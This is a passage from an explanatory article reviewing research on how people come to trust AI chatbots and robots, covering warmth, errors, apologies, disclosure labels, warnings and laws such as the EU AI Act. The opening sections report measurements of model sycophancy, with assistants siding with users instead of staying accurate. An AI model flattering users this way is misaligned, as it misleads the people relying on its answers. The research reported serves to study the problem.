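| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy-first prompt | Balanced prompt |
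|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |

The balanced prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more on all four models tested, without making them colder. The accuracy-first prompt still produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy, so part of the trade-off remained. The researchers tuned the balanced prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

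Other work suggests that warmth and sycophancy are linked inside the models. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, and it also became less warm. This happened even after they removed the sycophantic component from their measure of warmth. The link varies between models, though. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 13 models played characters of differing agreeableness, and in nine of them the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The other four did not show this pattern, and in one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, agreeable characters tended to be less sycophantic.

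That variation points to training as the source. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns kindness from their conversations may learn to do the same. The people who rate a model's replies during training may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. If so, better examples should help, and the researchers propose training models on replies that disagree warmly but honestly, as a skilled therapist might.

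Shi and colleagues tried something similar with their three small models, matching the tone to the task: direct replies for mathematics, firm ones for correcting the user and warm ones for emotional support. Honesty under pressure changed by −8, +20 and −6 points, compared with −23, −9 and −13 when every reply was warm. Matching the tone also had drawbacks, including an 11-point drop in Llama's coding score, and it did not make the models reliably more empathetic. All three still sided with the user more than 90% of the time on the sycophancy test, as they had before retraining.

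## Does seeing mistakes bring trust back into line?

Most of the experiments so far studied people's first meeting with a machine. If experience corrected inaccurate first impressions, a likeable face or voice would matter only until the first few mistakes. One influential finding suggests that human-like design slows this correction.

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, ran three experiments in which people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents broke down less easily, a resistance that the researchers called trust resilience. According to de Visser and colleagues, the effect was larger when people faced more uncertainty.

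### When resilience helps and when it harms

Resilient trust is useful after a one-off error and harmful when errors will continue, but the first error looks the same in both cases.

An example with invented numbers shows how trust ought to move. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a delivery robot is sound, in which case it succeeds on 95% of trips. The user also allows a 10% chance that it has a fault, in which case it succeeds on only half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives these results:

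| What the user has seen | Chance that the robot is faulty | Expected success on the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 90% |
| One failure | 53% | 71% |
| One failure, then five successes | 4% | 93% |
| Two failures in a row | 92% | 54% |

One failure should sharply lower the user's trust, because a faulty robot fails ten times as often as a sound one. If the failure was a fluke, a handful of good trips should restore that trust. Calibrated trust therefore drops and recovers quickly. Resilient trust hardly changes, so the user keeps using a sound robot after a fluke but also keeps relying on a faulty one.

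In de Visser's experiments the advice kept getting worse, so resilient trust looks like a fault. It would be a virtue only if the plain computer's advice was still better than people thought.

The effect may also be hard to reproduce. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice went from always right to always wrong in four steps. Trust fell differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each person got advice from all four, which may have made it easier to notice that they were all getting worse.

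### A robot that interrupts

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied a robot whose mistakes were easy to notice. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it spoke from the same script without moving.

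Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a study in which people interacted repeatedly with the robot Pepper. Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions, each of which had four minutes of small talk followed by two joint tasks. In one task, participants imagined being stranded on an island and chose one of three survival items, and Pepper argued for a different one. In the other, they ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing Pepper's critique. In the third interaction, Pepper interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with nonsensical reasons.

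Trust ratings fell sharply for both versions of the Pepper robot. The robot's influence score, which reflects how often people changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*.

The researchers also used a wearable sensor to track oxygen levels in the front of the brain, and measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva. When the animated Pepper made errors, activity rose in one region that responds to uncertainty and broken norms and in another that helps people work out what others intend. The still robot's errors did not produce this pattern. Oxytocin, which people usually associate with bonding, rose during both robots' errors, but higher oxytocin was reliably linked to lower trust only with the animated robot. The researchers suggest that the hormone acts as a warning in this setting,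 and that people took the animated robot's errors as bad manners and the still robot's as glitches.

Some reports of the study claim more than this. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell "faster and more dramatically". Fortune reprinted an article by the researchers under the headline *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up*. But in that article, Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged both trust and the robot's influence, whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. "Faster" is particularly hard to support, because participants rated their trust once after each interaction and only one interaction contained errors.

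Expressiveness did affect the link between trust and behaviour. People who trusted the animated robot less also took less of its advice, but trust ratings did not predict what people did with the still robot. This difference can arise even if both groups lose the same amount of trust on average. The paper's abstract says that expressiveness "amplified" the effects of errors and can make them disproportionately damaging to trust, but the details it gives concern brain activity, hormones and how these relate to trust and influence.

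Participants could still have lost moderately more trust in the animated robot. With about 25 men per version, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, around 0.8 standard deviations. The participants were all young men, and the errors came last, when they may also have been tired. Topoglu and colleagues found small but consistent support for the link between oxytocin and lower trust in further analyses where the order varied.

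Even with these limits, the study gives no evidence that a lively manner protects trust in a robot when it makes mistakes. But people could easily tell that Pepper was interrupting them, whereas a wrong answer about physics can sound exactly like a right one.

### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to discount a chatbot whose errors are hard to see. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those again. The instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong.

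In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. It was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

The experiments differed in a few respects:

- In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about.
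- Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers.
- Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so every switch was a mistake. About half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that stated the answer without giving a reason.
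- In Experiment 4, 263 adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback.

The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, according to its record on the first four.

| Experiment | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conversation, with feedback, unsure participants | 95% | 80% | 61% |
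| 2. Conversation, no feedback, unsure participants | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Conversation, with feedback, confident participants | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. Conversation, no feedback, confident participants | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3. One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4. GPT-5, with feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human adviser, with feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

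Without feedback, the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was. In Experiment 2, a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had always been right. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong chatbot did 10 points better than the always-right one, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

With feedback, people adjusted, but those who were unsure of their own answer did not adjust enough. In Experiment 1, 61% of them still switched to the answer of a chatbot that had just been wrong four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, so the conversation added about 20 percentage points. These students' trust had fallen further than their reliance. They rated their willingness to follow the chatbot's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for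 the always-right version.

In Experiment 3, 67% of the students gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. This was a sensible choice given what they knew, because the feedback had just shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the chatbot had been right on all four. They went wrong because the researchers had the chatbot argue for a false answer on the fifth question. A good record makes a system's rare errors more dangerous, and calibrating trust to average reliability can't prevent that.

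Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and people lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 won 83% of its disagreements on the first question, which left little room for trust to rise. Experiment 3 fits this conclusion less well. Feedback cut the always-wrong chatbot's success from 48% to 21%, but it also raised the always-right chatbot's success from 38% to 67%. Each group had only about 50 students, but a rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. When people are confident enough to resist at first, seeing a chatbot's successes seems to raise trust about as much as seeing its failures lowers it.

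### What the conversation adds

Comparing the chatbot with the one-line hint helps show how much this effect depends on conversation. People who got feedback followed the hint more often when its record was good, just as they did with the chatbot. The difference was 19 percentage points for the hint and 46 for the chatbot, but few people followed hints overall. A perfect record multiplied the odds of following the hint by about five and the odds of following the chatbot by about eight, and the experiment could not reliably tell these effects apart. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may just learn whether a source is a good indicator, as they would with a barometer, without building rapport with it.

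Conversation had a strong effect of its own. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded 21% of the students who got feedback, nearly as many as the 25% who followed a non-conversational hint that had always been right.

Talking also gave people a chance to spot bad arguments. Among the students in Experiment 3 who got no feedback, the chatbot won 81% of its disagreements on the first four questions when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Hints showed no such gap (25% when true and 32% when false). Across all four experiments, the advantage for the truth was about 17 points among people who had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point among those who had been 50% confident. People mostly ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, and in those cases a conversation gives them little protection against bad arguments.

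Even the students who resisted a false argument did not become more wary of the chatbot. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Spotting an error is a separate step from lowering one's trust, which may need outside confirmation.

Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more of the questions correctly, but were no better at resisting the chatbot. Students who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it somewhat better.

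Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. Students who had talked to the always-wrong version thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The difference matters because a chatbot that makes honest mistakes about probability may still be useful for other subjects, while one set up to deceive is not safe to use for anything.

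Experiment 4 suggests that the chatbots persuaded people through fluent, detailed argument rather than by seeming human. A system can argue this way whether or not it has a face or a name. GPT-5 was much more persuasive than real people, although 94% of those who talked to it recognised it as an AI. A good record also did little for the human advisers, possibly because they undermined it by often backing correct answers with invented facts. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Their messages were also only about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

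These experiments probably overstate the problem in some ways. The students had no money at stake and talked to each chatbot for just over a minute on average. The chatbots were also following instructions to persuade, and an assistant that gets something wrong by accident might argue less forcefully.

The feedback, though, was better than people usually get, because it was immediate, correct and about one specific answer. Husk, the TikTok user in the opening example, had this kind of feedback because he knew how long he had been gone. Someone who asks the same assistant whether to change jobs may wait years for a result, and even then won't know how much the advice affected it.

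### Getting to know a machine

Five conversations in one sitting also don't capture the relationship that may develop over time. Psychologists who study trust between people distinguish competence-based trust, the belief that someone is able and reliable, from emotional trust, the belief that they care about you.

In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds in 40 people who each had three conversations with a social robot called Navel. In each conversation, the participant described a personal concern and drew a card, and Navel interpreted the card's symbols. With half of the participants, Navel was expressive and warm, used their name and remembered earlier topics. With the others, it kept a neutral face and a distant tone.

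Competence-based trust showed no reliable change over the three rounds, while emotional trust rose from 4.51 after the first to 4.86 after the third. The warm robot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional trust (5.07 against 4.36) and slightly higher on competence-based trust (4.63 against 4.30), though the second difference could be due to chance. Ning and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's competence early and develop emotional trust gradually, as they do with other people.

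The evidence for that order is modest. One rating's rise was reliable and the other's was not, but that doesn't prove the two developed differently, and the study did not test the difference directly. Everyone also drew the same cards in the same order, so a more appealing third card could have produced some of the rise. Navel was equally competent throughout, so there was no reason for competence-based trust to change. The study can't show whether that trust would have fallen if Navel had started making mistakes.

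A less prominent result may matter more for calibration. Participants became more certain of their ratings of the robot's competence between the first and second rounds, even though nothing in a card reading can show whether the robot was right. Jones's students had a similar problem when nobody told them the answers. People can mistake time spent talking to a machine for experience of how reliable it is.

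If the pattern holds over months, it could make an unreliable companion harder to give up. An owner might learn that a robot gives poor advice about medicines but still feel that it cares, and keep asking it for advice. To test this, researchers would have to lower a robot's accuracy after people had grown attached to it.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

After making an error, a system can also attempt what researchers call trust repair, usually by apologising, explaining what went wrong or promising to do better.

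In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on building work. In one task the robot delivered foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it went to a storage area to count the remaining bricks. After a success, it showed a glad face and a brief confirmation. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

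Trust rose after successes and dropped sharply after failures. After the apology, trust recovered 44% in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. That is roughly what a careful observer should conclude, since an apology is direct evidence of good communication but weak evidence about the next delivery. Because the study varied the task but not the apology, some of this trust might have returned without one.

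An apology can restore trust even when the robot hasn't improved. Suppose that a delivery robot's reliability falls from 80% to 60% and a worker's trust falls by the same amount. If an apology wins back 44% of the lost trust, the worker now expects the robot to succeed about 69% of the time, which is overtrust. If the failure was a fluke and reliability is still 80%, the same apology corrects undertrust. Resilience has the same strength and weakness as repair. In de Visser's experiments, the differences in trust between more and less human-like agents largely disappeared when the agents also used human-like repair behaviour. A maker may therefore be able to get much of the effect of a human-like face by adding a few well-chosen sentences.

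The three methods differ in how much they tell the user. An apology admits the error but need not give its cause. An explanation can be much more useful if it is true and specific. For example, if a robot says it miscounts bricks in poor light, the worker knows when to check its count, which improves the match between trust and reliability case by case. This agrees with the title finding of *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. But an explanation that only sounds plausible may win just as much trust, and few users could tell the difference. Users can check a promise against later behavior, but only if later failures are visible.

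Attempts to repair trust also seem to become less effective as mistakes are repeated. In a 2023 experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, a robot co-worker made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denial was the least effective. This limit protects users when a robot keeps failing, since by the second failure in the earlier example the user should already be fairly sure that something is wrong.

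An apology can also help by revealing an error that the user would otherwise have missed. In Jones's experiments, people adjusted their reliance only when somebody told them the right answers, and outside a laboratory the assistant may be the only one able to do that. If an assistant corrected its earlier answer about a drug dose, the user would rightly trust it less. This works only if the system detects its own mistakes and the user acts on the admission. In the virtual emergency, most people still followed the robot after it had admitted its wrong turns.

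## Does telling people that it is a machine, or that it can fail, help?

Unlike an apology, disclosure can come before a system makes a mistake. Makers use it to tell people that the system is a machine ("I am an AI"), which changes what listeners believe about the speaker, or how often it fails ("I am wrong about one time in five"), which changes what they believe about its answers. Someone may know that a voice belongs to a machine without knowing how often it is right. People who think that computers don't make mistakes might even trust a voice more after learning that it is artificial.

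### What people do when a machine identifies itself

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When customers didn't know that the caller was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. That leaves about a fifth of the sales, or about 80% of what inexperienced workers sold (4 × 0.203 = 0.81).

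The script and the bot's skill stayed the same, but customers who knew it was a bot were curt with it and found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the researchers also varied the timing, telling some customers at the start and others only later. Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later or when customers had used AI before.

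Sales are an imperfect measure of whether a bot deserves trust, because it can sell people products they don't need. Some customers who hung up may have been better off for it.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem because it used a game in which players gained when they cooperated. The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains most by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a human or a bot, and gave about half of them false information about which it was.

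People cooperated more with bots (46% of rounds) than with humans (41%), whatever they believed about their partner. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which cancelled the real bots' advantage. The belief made no reliable difference in the first round but did in the second and third, even among people whose partners had made the same moves. The effect lasted through all 50 rounds, although the bots kept cooperating. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human made little difference to how they behaved.

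This distrust hurt the players too, since those who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58). The bots also learned to expect less from people who knew they were playing a bot, which made the bots less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A label that lowers trust can therefore make a system perform worse for the person who has read it.

In both experiments, trust fell although the bot was at least as good as the typical human alternative, so the fall wasn't calibration. Suppose two telephone advisers are right 90% and 50% of the time, and a caller who thinks they are people expects both to be right 70% of the time. If learning that they are machines lowers both expectations by 20 points, the caller will be right about the poor adviser but will underestimate the good one by 40 points. The total error is unchanged, and the caller still can't tell which adviser is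 better.

A label would improve calibration only if it lowered trust in bad systems more than in good ones, or if machines were generally worse than people at the task. Neither experiment varied the quality of its bots, so they can't rule out that a label lowers trust more in the bad ones. People may also have reasons other than competence to prefer a human seller, such as being able to hold someone to a promise.

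### When the label matters less

Newer experiments find smaller effects in some settings. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with a Chinese freight platform whose voice bot phoned 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing that the caller was a bot reduced drivers' response rates by about 11%, far less than the earlier 80% drop in sales. The drivers may have cared more about the job than about who was offering it, and may also have been more used to automated callers than customers were in 2019.

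Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports recent research on social games in which people still showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was making the other side's decisions. They behaved normally when they weren't sure.

Disclosure can also make people more comfortable. Texas A&M (2026) describes research on booking chatbots in which inaccuracy made users more uneasy than any other flaw. Errors were more unsettling when the chatbot sounded more human, because users expected it to behave like a person. Simple disclosure can reduce this unease, according to the article. That helps the hotel but may not improve calibration, because a guest who is less disturbed by a wrong room rate may also be less likely to check the next one.

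When people already know they are talking to a machine, a label saying so may change nothing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Some saw a notice that it was an AI, some saw the same notice with a statement that it intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. The AI notice alone did not reduce persuasion. Adding the statement of intent cut persuasion by 6.8 points, or about half. This effect did not depend on how much people had supported the policy beforehand, and it was not caused by people ending the conversation early.

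The statement of intent worked because it gave people a reason to doubt what they were hearing, which the word "AI" no longer did. But persuasion measures how far people changed their minds, regardless of whether the arguments were sound, so a warning that halves the influence of false arguments might also halve the influence of true ones.

### General warnings

Most chatbots now carry a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested that line on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three patients from written descriptions that fitted two illnesses equally well, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the warning was displayed and 15.3% of the time when it was not.

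This result is weaker than the title suggests. Given the margin of error, the warning could have roughly halved the rate of switching or doubled it. The students already gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people give to advice in similar experiments, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. And because the descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, no switch was clearly right or wrong.

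*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) did separate right advice from wrong. In the study, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice generated by GPT-4o, which the researchers had deliberately made good or bad, and answered again. For about a quarter of them, each piece of advice ended with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information". The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer, and how often they followed advice that would not. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards the suggested number.

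| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, no reminder | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Logic questions, reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Jars, no reminder | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars, reminder | 74% | 53% | 21 points |

On the logic questions, the reminder to verify advice seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. On the jars, they followed both kinds slightly less often, by margins that could be due to chance. A likely reason for the difference is that people could check the logic questions using what was on the page, but couldn't check the jars because many of the beans were out of sight.

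The logic result needs to be replicated, because it rests on two questions and a p-value of 0.04. The researchers tested three ways of changing the advice and scored the jars by three definitions of following it, so one result of that strength could easily have arisen by chance. The reminder also didn't reliably raise the number of correct final answers. But with the reminder, people who followed bad advice on the logic questions gained less confidence than people who followed good advice. The other two methods, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer, did not have this benefit on those questions.

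A reminder may also make people more cautious with a tool they use for real work. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 computer science students did an assignment with a GPT-4 tutor, and for some of them every reply ended with a caution about its accuracy. On the first question, the tutor gave many students poor explanations. Marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after students consulted it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point out of seven.

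Of the students who saw the cautions, 42% left their first answer unchanged, compared with 36% of the others. Those who saw the cautions made about 1.0 changes on average, out of a possible four, while the others made 1.3. The researchers conclude that such cautions may reduce overreliance on wrong advice. Since the tutor was mostly unhelpful on this question, we can't tell from the data whether the cautions would also have made students less likely to follow good advice.

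The same experiment shows that disclosure can raise expectations too far. People easily mistake a description of a system's goals for a description of its abilities. Some students in the experiment first read what the tutor would and wouldn't do, either as a short summary or as its full instructions. After reading this, they expected the tutor to be more helpful than they had before. After using it, they lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 for students who had read an unrelated text.

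Warnings about health advice have had inconsistent effects. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Disclaimers went with a greater wish for a second opinion in some conversations but not in others. Between 11% and 36% of people agreed that the inaccurate replies were accurate, so there were mistaken judgments for a warning to correct. But the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect, because their wording varied and the conversations differed in other ways.

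### Scepticism is not the same as checking

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review such experiments and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they cover. They separate three steps that most studies treat as one: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on what the check shows. A warning mainly targets the first step, and people can be suspicious of a system in general without doubting the answer in front of them.

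In an experiment reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, people read a misleading article about trickle-down economics, and some then read ChatGPT's standard warning. They rated their trust in AI-generated content and their agreement with claims such as that tax cuts for corporations and high earners benefit everyone. Blanchard and colleagues report that interventions aimed at the source made people more sceptical of AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific misinformation.

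Jones's students had also been warned that the adviser might be wrong, and without feedback many of them still gave way to it.

Warnings may also lose their effect with repetition. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, a warning on every answer is unnecessary nine times in ten, like an alarm that usually goes off by mistake. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning over time, and suggest varying its wording or showing it only in situations where errors are common. Their participants saw the warning only four times, so the experiment does not show how well a familiar warning works.

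### Warnings that give details

Telling people that an assistant is "wrong about one time in five" is more informative than saying it "can make mistakes", but people also need to know how accurate they are themselves. By the formula used for the drone task, an assistant that is right 80% of the time will be right in 68% of its disagreements with a person who is right 65% of the time, but in only 31% of its disagreements with a person who is right 90% of the time. Given the same accurate figure, the first person should follow the assistant when they disagree and the second should overrule it.

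A system's average accuracy also hides the pattern of its errors. If the imaginary assistant that knows cooking much better than law truthfully announced that it is right three times in four, its users would still misjudge it on both subjects. A warning that it gets nearly half of legal questions wrong would improve resolution as well as average trust.

Evidence for targeted warnings is promising but thin. A review by Blanchard and colleagues cites one set of experiments, by Cabrera and others, in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three tasks, these descriptions helped people spot errors and rely on the system more appropriately. None of the studies in the review compared warnings about different subjects within a single experiment, so they don't show how much more carefully people check, say, a drug dose than a recipe.

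In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to judge 15 assessments by an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Before starting, one group learned about a specific limitation, that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness could alter the system's verdict on the same mole. Four other groups saw either no examples or examples of confident or uncertain predictions. Explaining the limitation was the only approach that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of each case matched the system's performance, although the paper's summary does not describe the effect as an improvement.

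Which set of 15 cases people saw mattered much more than what they had read beforehand. Yet their ratings did not become better calibrated as they went along. That isn't surprising, because participants, like Jones's students without feedback, were never told the right answers.

Where the information appears may also matter. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment on disclosing the accuracy and data quality of AI systems, and recommends putting these details beside the system's advice rather than in separate documentation. Users in the experiment rarely worked out for themselves whether most systems in their market were poor or good, and continued to rely on them too much or too little.

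### Warnings in speech

These experiments on limits all used written warnings, so their results may not carry over to spoken ones. A spoken warning is harder to skip than small print, but it takes several seconds each time and users can't look back at it. If the maker shortens it or moves it to the speaker's companion app, people who only talk to the device will miss some or all of it.

The little evidence from speaking machines isn't encouraging. The robot in the drone task said at the start that it could make mistakes, and the one in the virtual emergency admitted its wrong turns, but people mostly followed both. The truck-driver experiment used real telephone calls, but tested only the effect of telling people that they were talking to a machine. To find out whether a spoken warning helps, researchers would have to give the same warning aloud and in writing, and count separately how often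 people follow right and wrong advice. A fixed warning, spoken or written, can't show which answers are wrong, because that would take a signal that changes from answer to answer.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly required that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever a system's risk class, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. Makers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A metal robot that rolls up to a hospital bed may therefore need no announcement, but a natural-sounding voice on the telephone does.

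Under this rule, a European company could no longer use the most profitable version of Luo's sales call, in which the bot never identified itself. It couldn't use late disclosure either.

Article 50 also covers synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric data, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray. Makers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The law firm Cobalt reports that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

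California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that offer human-like social interaction and can sustain a relationship, and largely exempts customer-service bots and ordinary smart speakers. If a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must give clear notice that it is not human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default repeat this notice at least every three hours and suggest a break.

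Some researchers doubt that such reminders work. In *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argues that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could increase the attachment that lawmakers want to reduce. Her argument draws on related evidence, not on a trial of the three-hour rule.

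American rules on telephone calls focus on consent. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent and must identify the business responsible for the call. The ruling did not itself require callers to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. The commission proposed that requirement in August 2024, but it would also concern identity rather than reliability.

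China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. The draft requires providers to tell users prominently that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. Providers must also remind users of this, for example in a pop-up window, at first use, at each new login and when users show signs of becoming dependent on the service, and must suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. The final wording may differ.

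None of these provisions requires a maker to tell users how often its system is right. The AI Act comes closest in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, whose makers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. But these go to the organisation that runs the system, which may be a hospital, and not necessarily to the patient who hears the system's answer. According to Ropes & Gray, the EU has also postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *When Life Gives You AI* argues for enforceable minimum standards of disclosure that would cover accuracy, even if the information is incomplete.

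Liability can put pressure on makers where disclosure rules don't. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which the airline's chatbot had misled a passenger. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

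## Should the machine be made less human-like?

People can learn from a label that a voice belongs to a machine, but the voice still sounds just as human. Makers can also weaken or remove the cues that make a machine seem like a person, which researchers call de-anthropomorphizing. This might prevent some overtrust, but it might also put people off a machine that is usually right.

### What a maker can take away

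Human-like design comes in layers, and a maker can remove one and keep the others.

| Layer | Human-like version | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Face and body | A head with eyes, or a human photo beside the chat | A wheeled base, or a robot icon |
| Gestures | Nodding and eye contact while listening | Only the movements that the task needs |
| Voice | Breaths, "um" and natural intonation | A flat or audibly processed voice |
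| Name and gender | "Alex", referred to as "he" or "she" | A product name, referred to as "it" |
| "I" | "I don't have a physical form" | "Language models do not have a physical form" |
| Claims of feeling | "I'm so sorry to hear that" | No claim to feel anything |
| Small talk | "Happy to help!" before the answer | The answer alone |

*Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023), a paper on dialogue systems, gives an example of making a text reply less human-like. A user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. In the original reply, the chatbot denies having a body but calls itself "I" and ends with "I understand that many people enjoy" the sensation. The rewritten reply replaces "I" with "language models" and ends by saying that the data used to develop the model suggests many people enjoy it. The new version is clumsier but more accurate about where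 the claim comes from.

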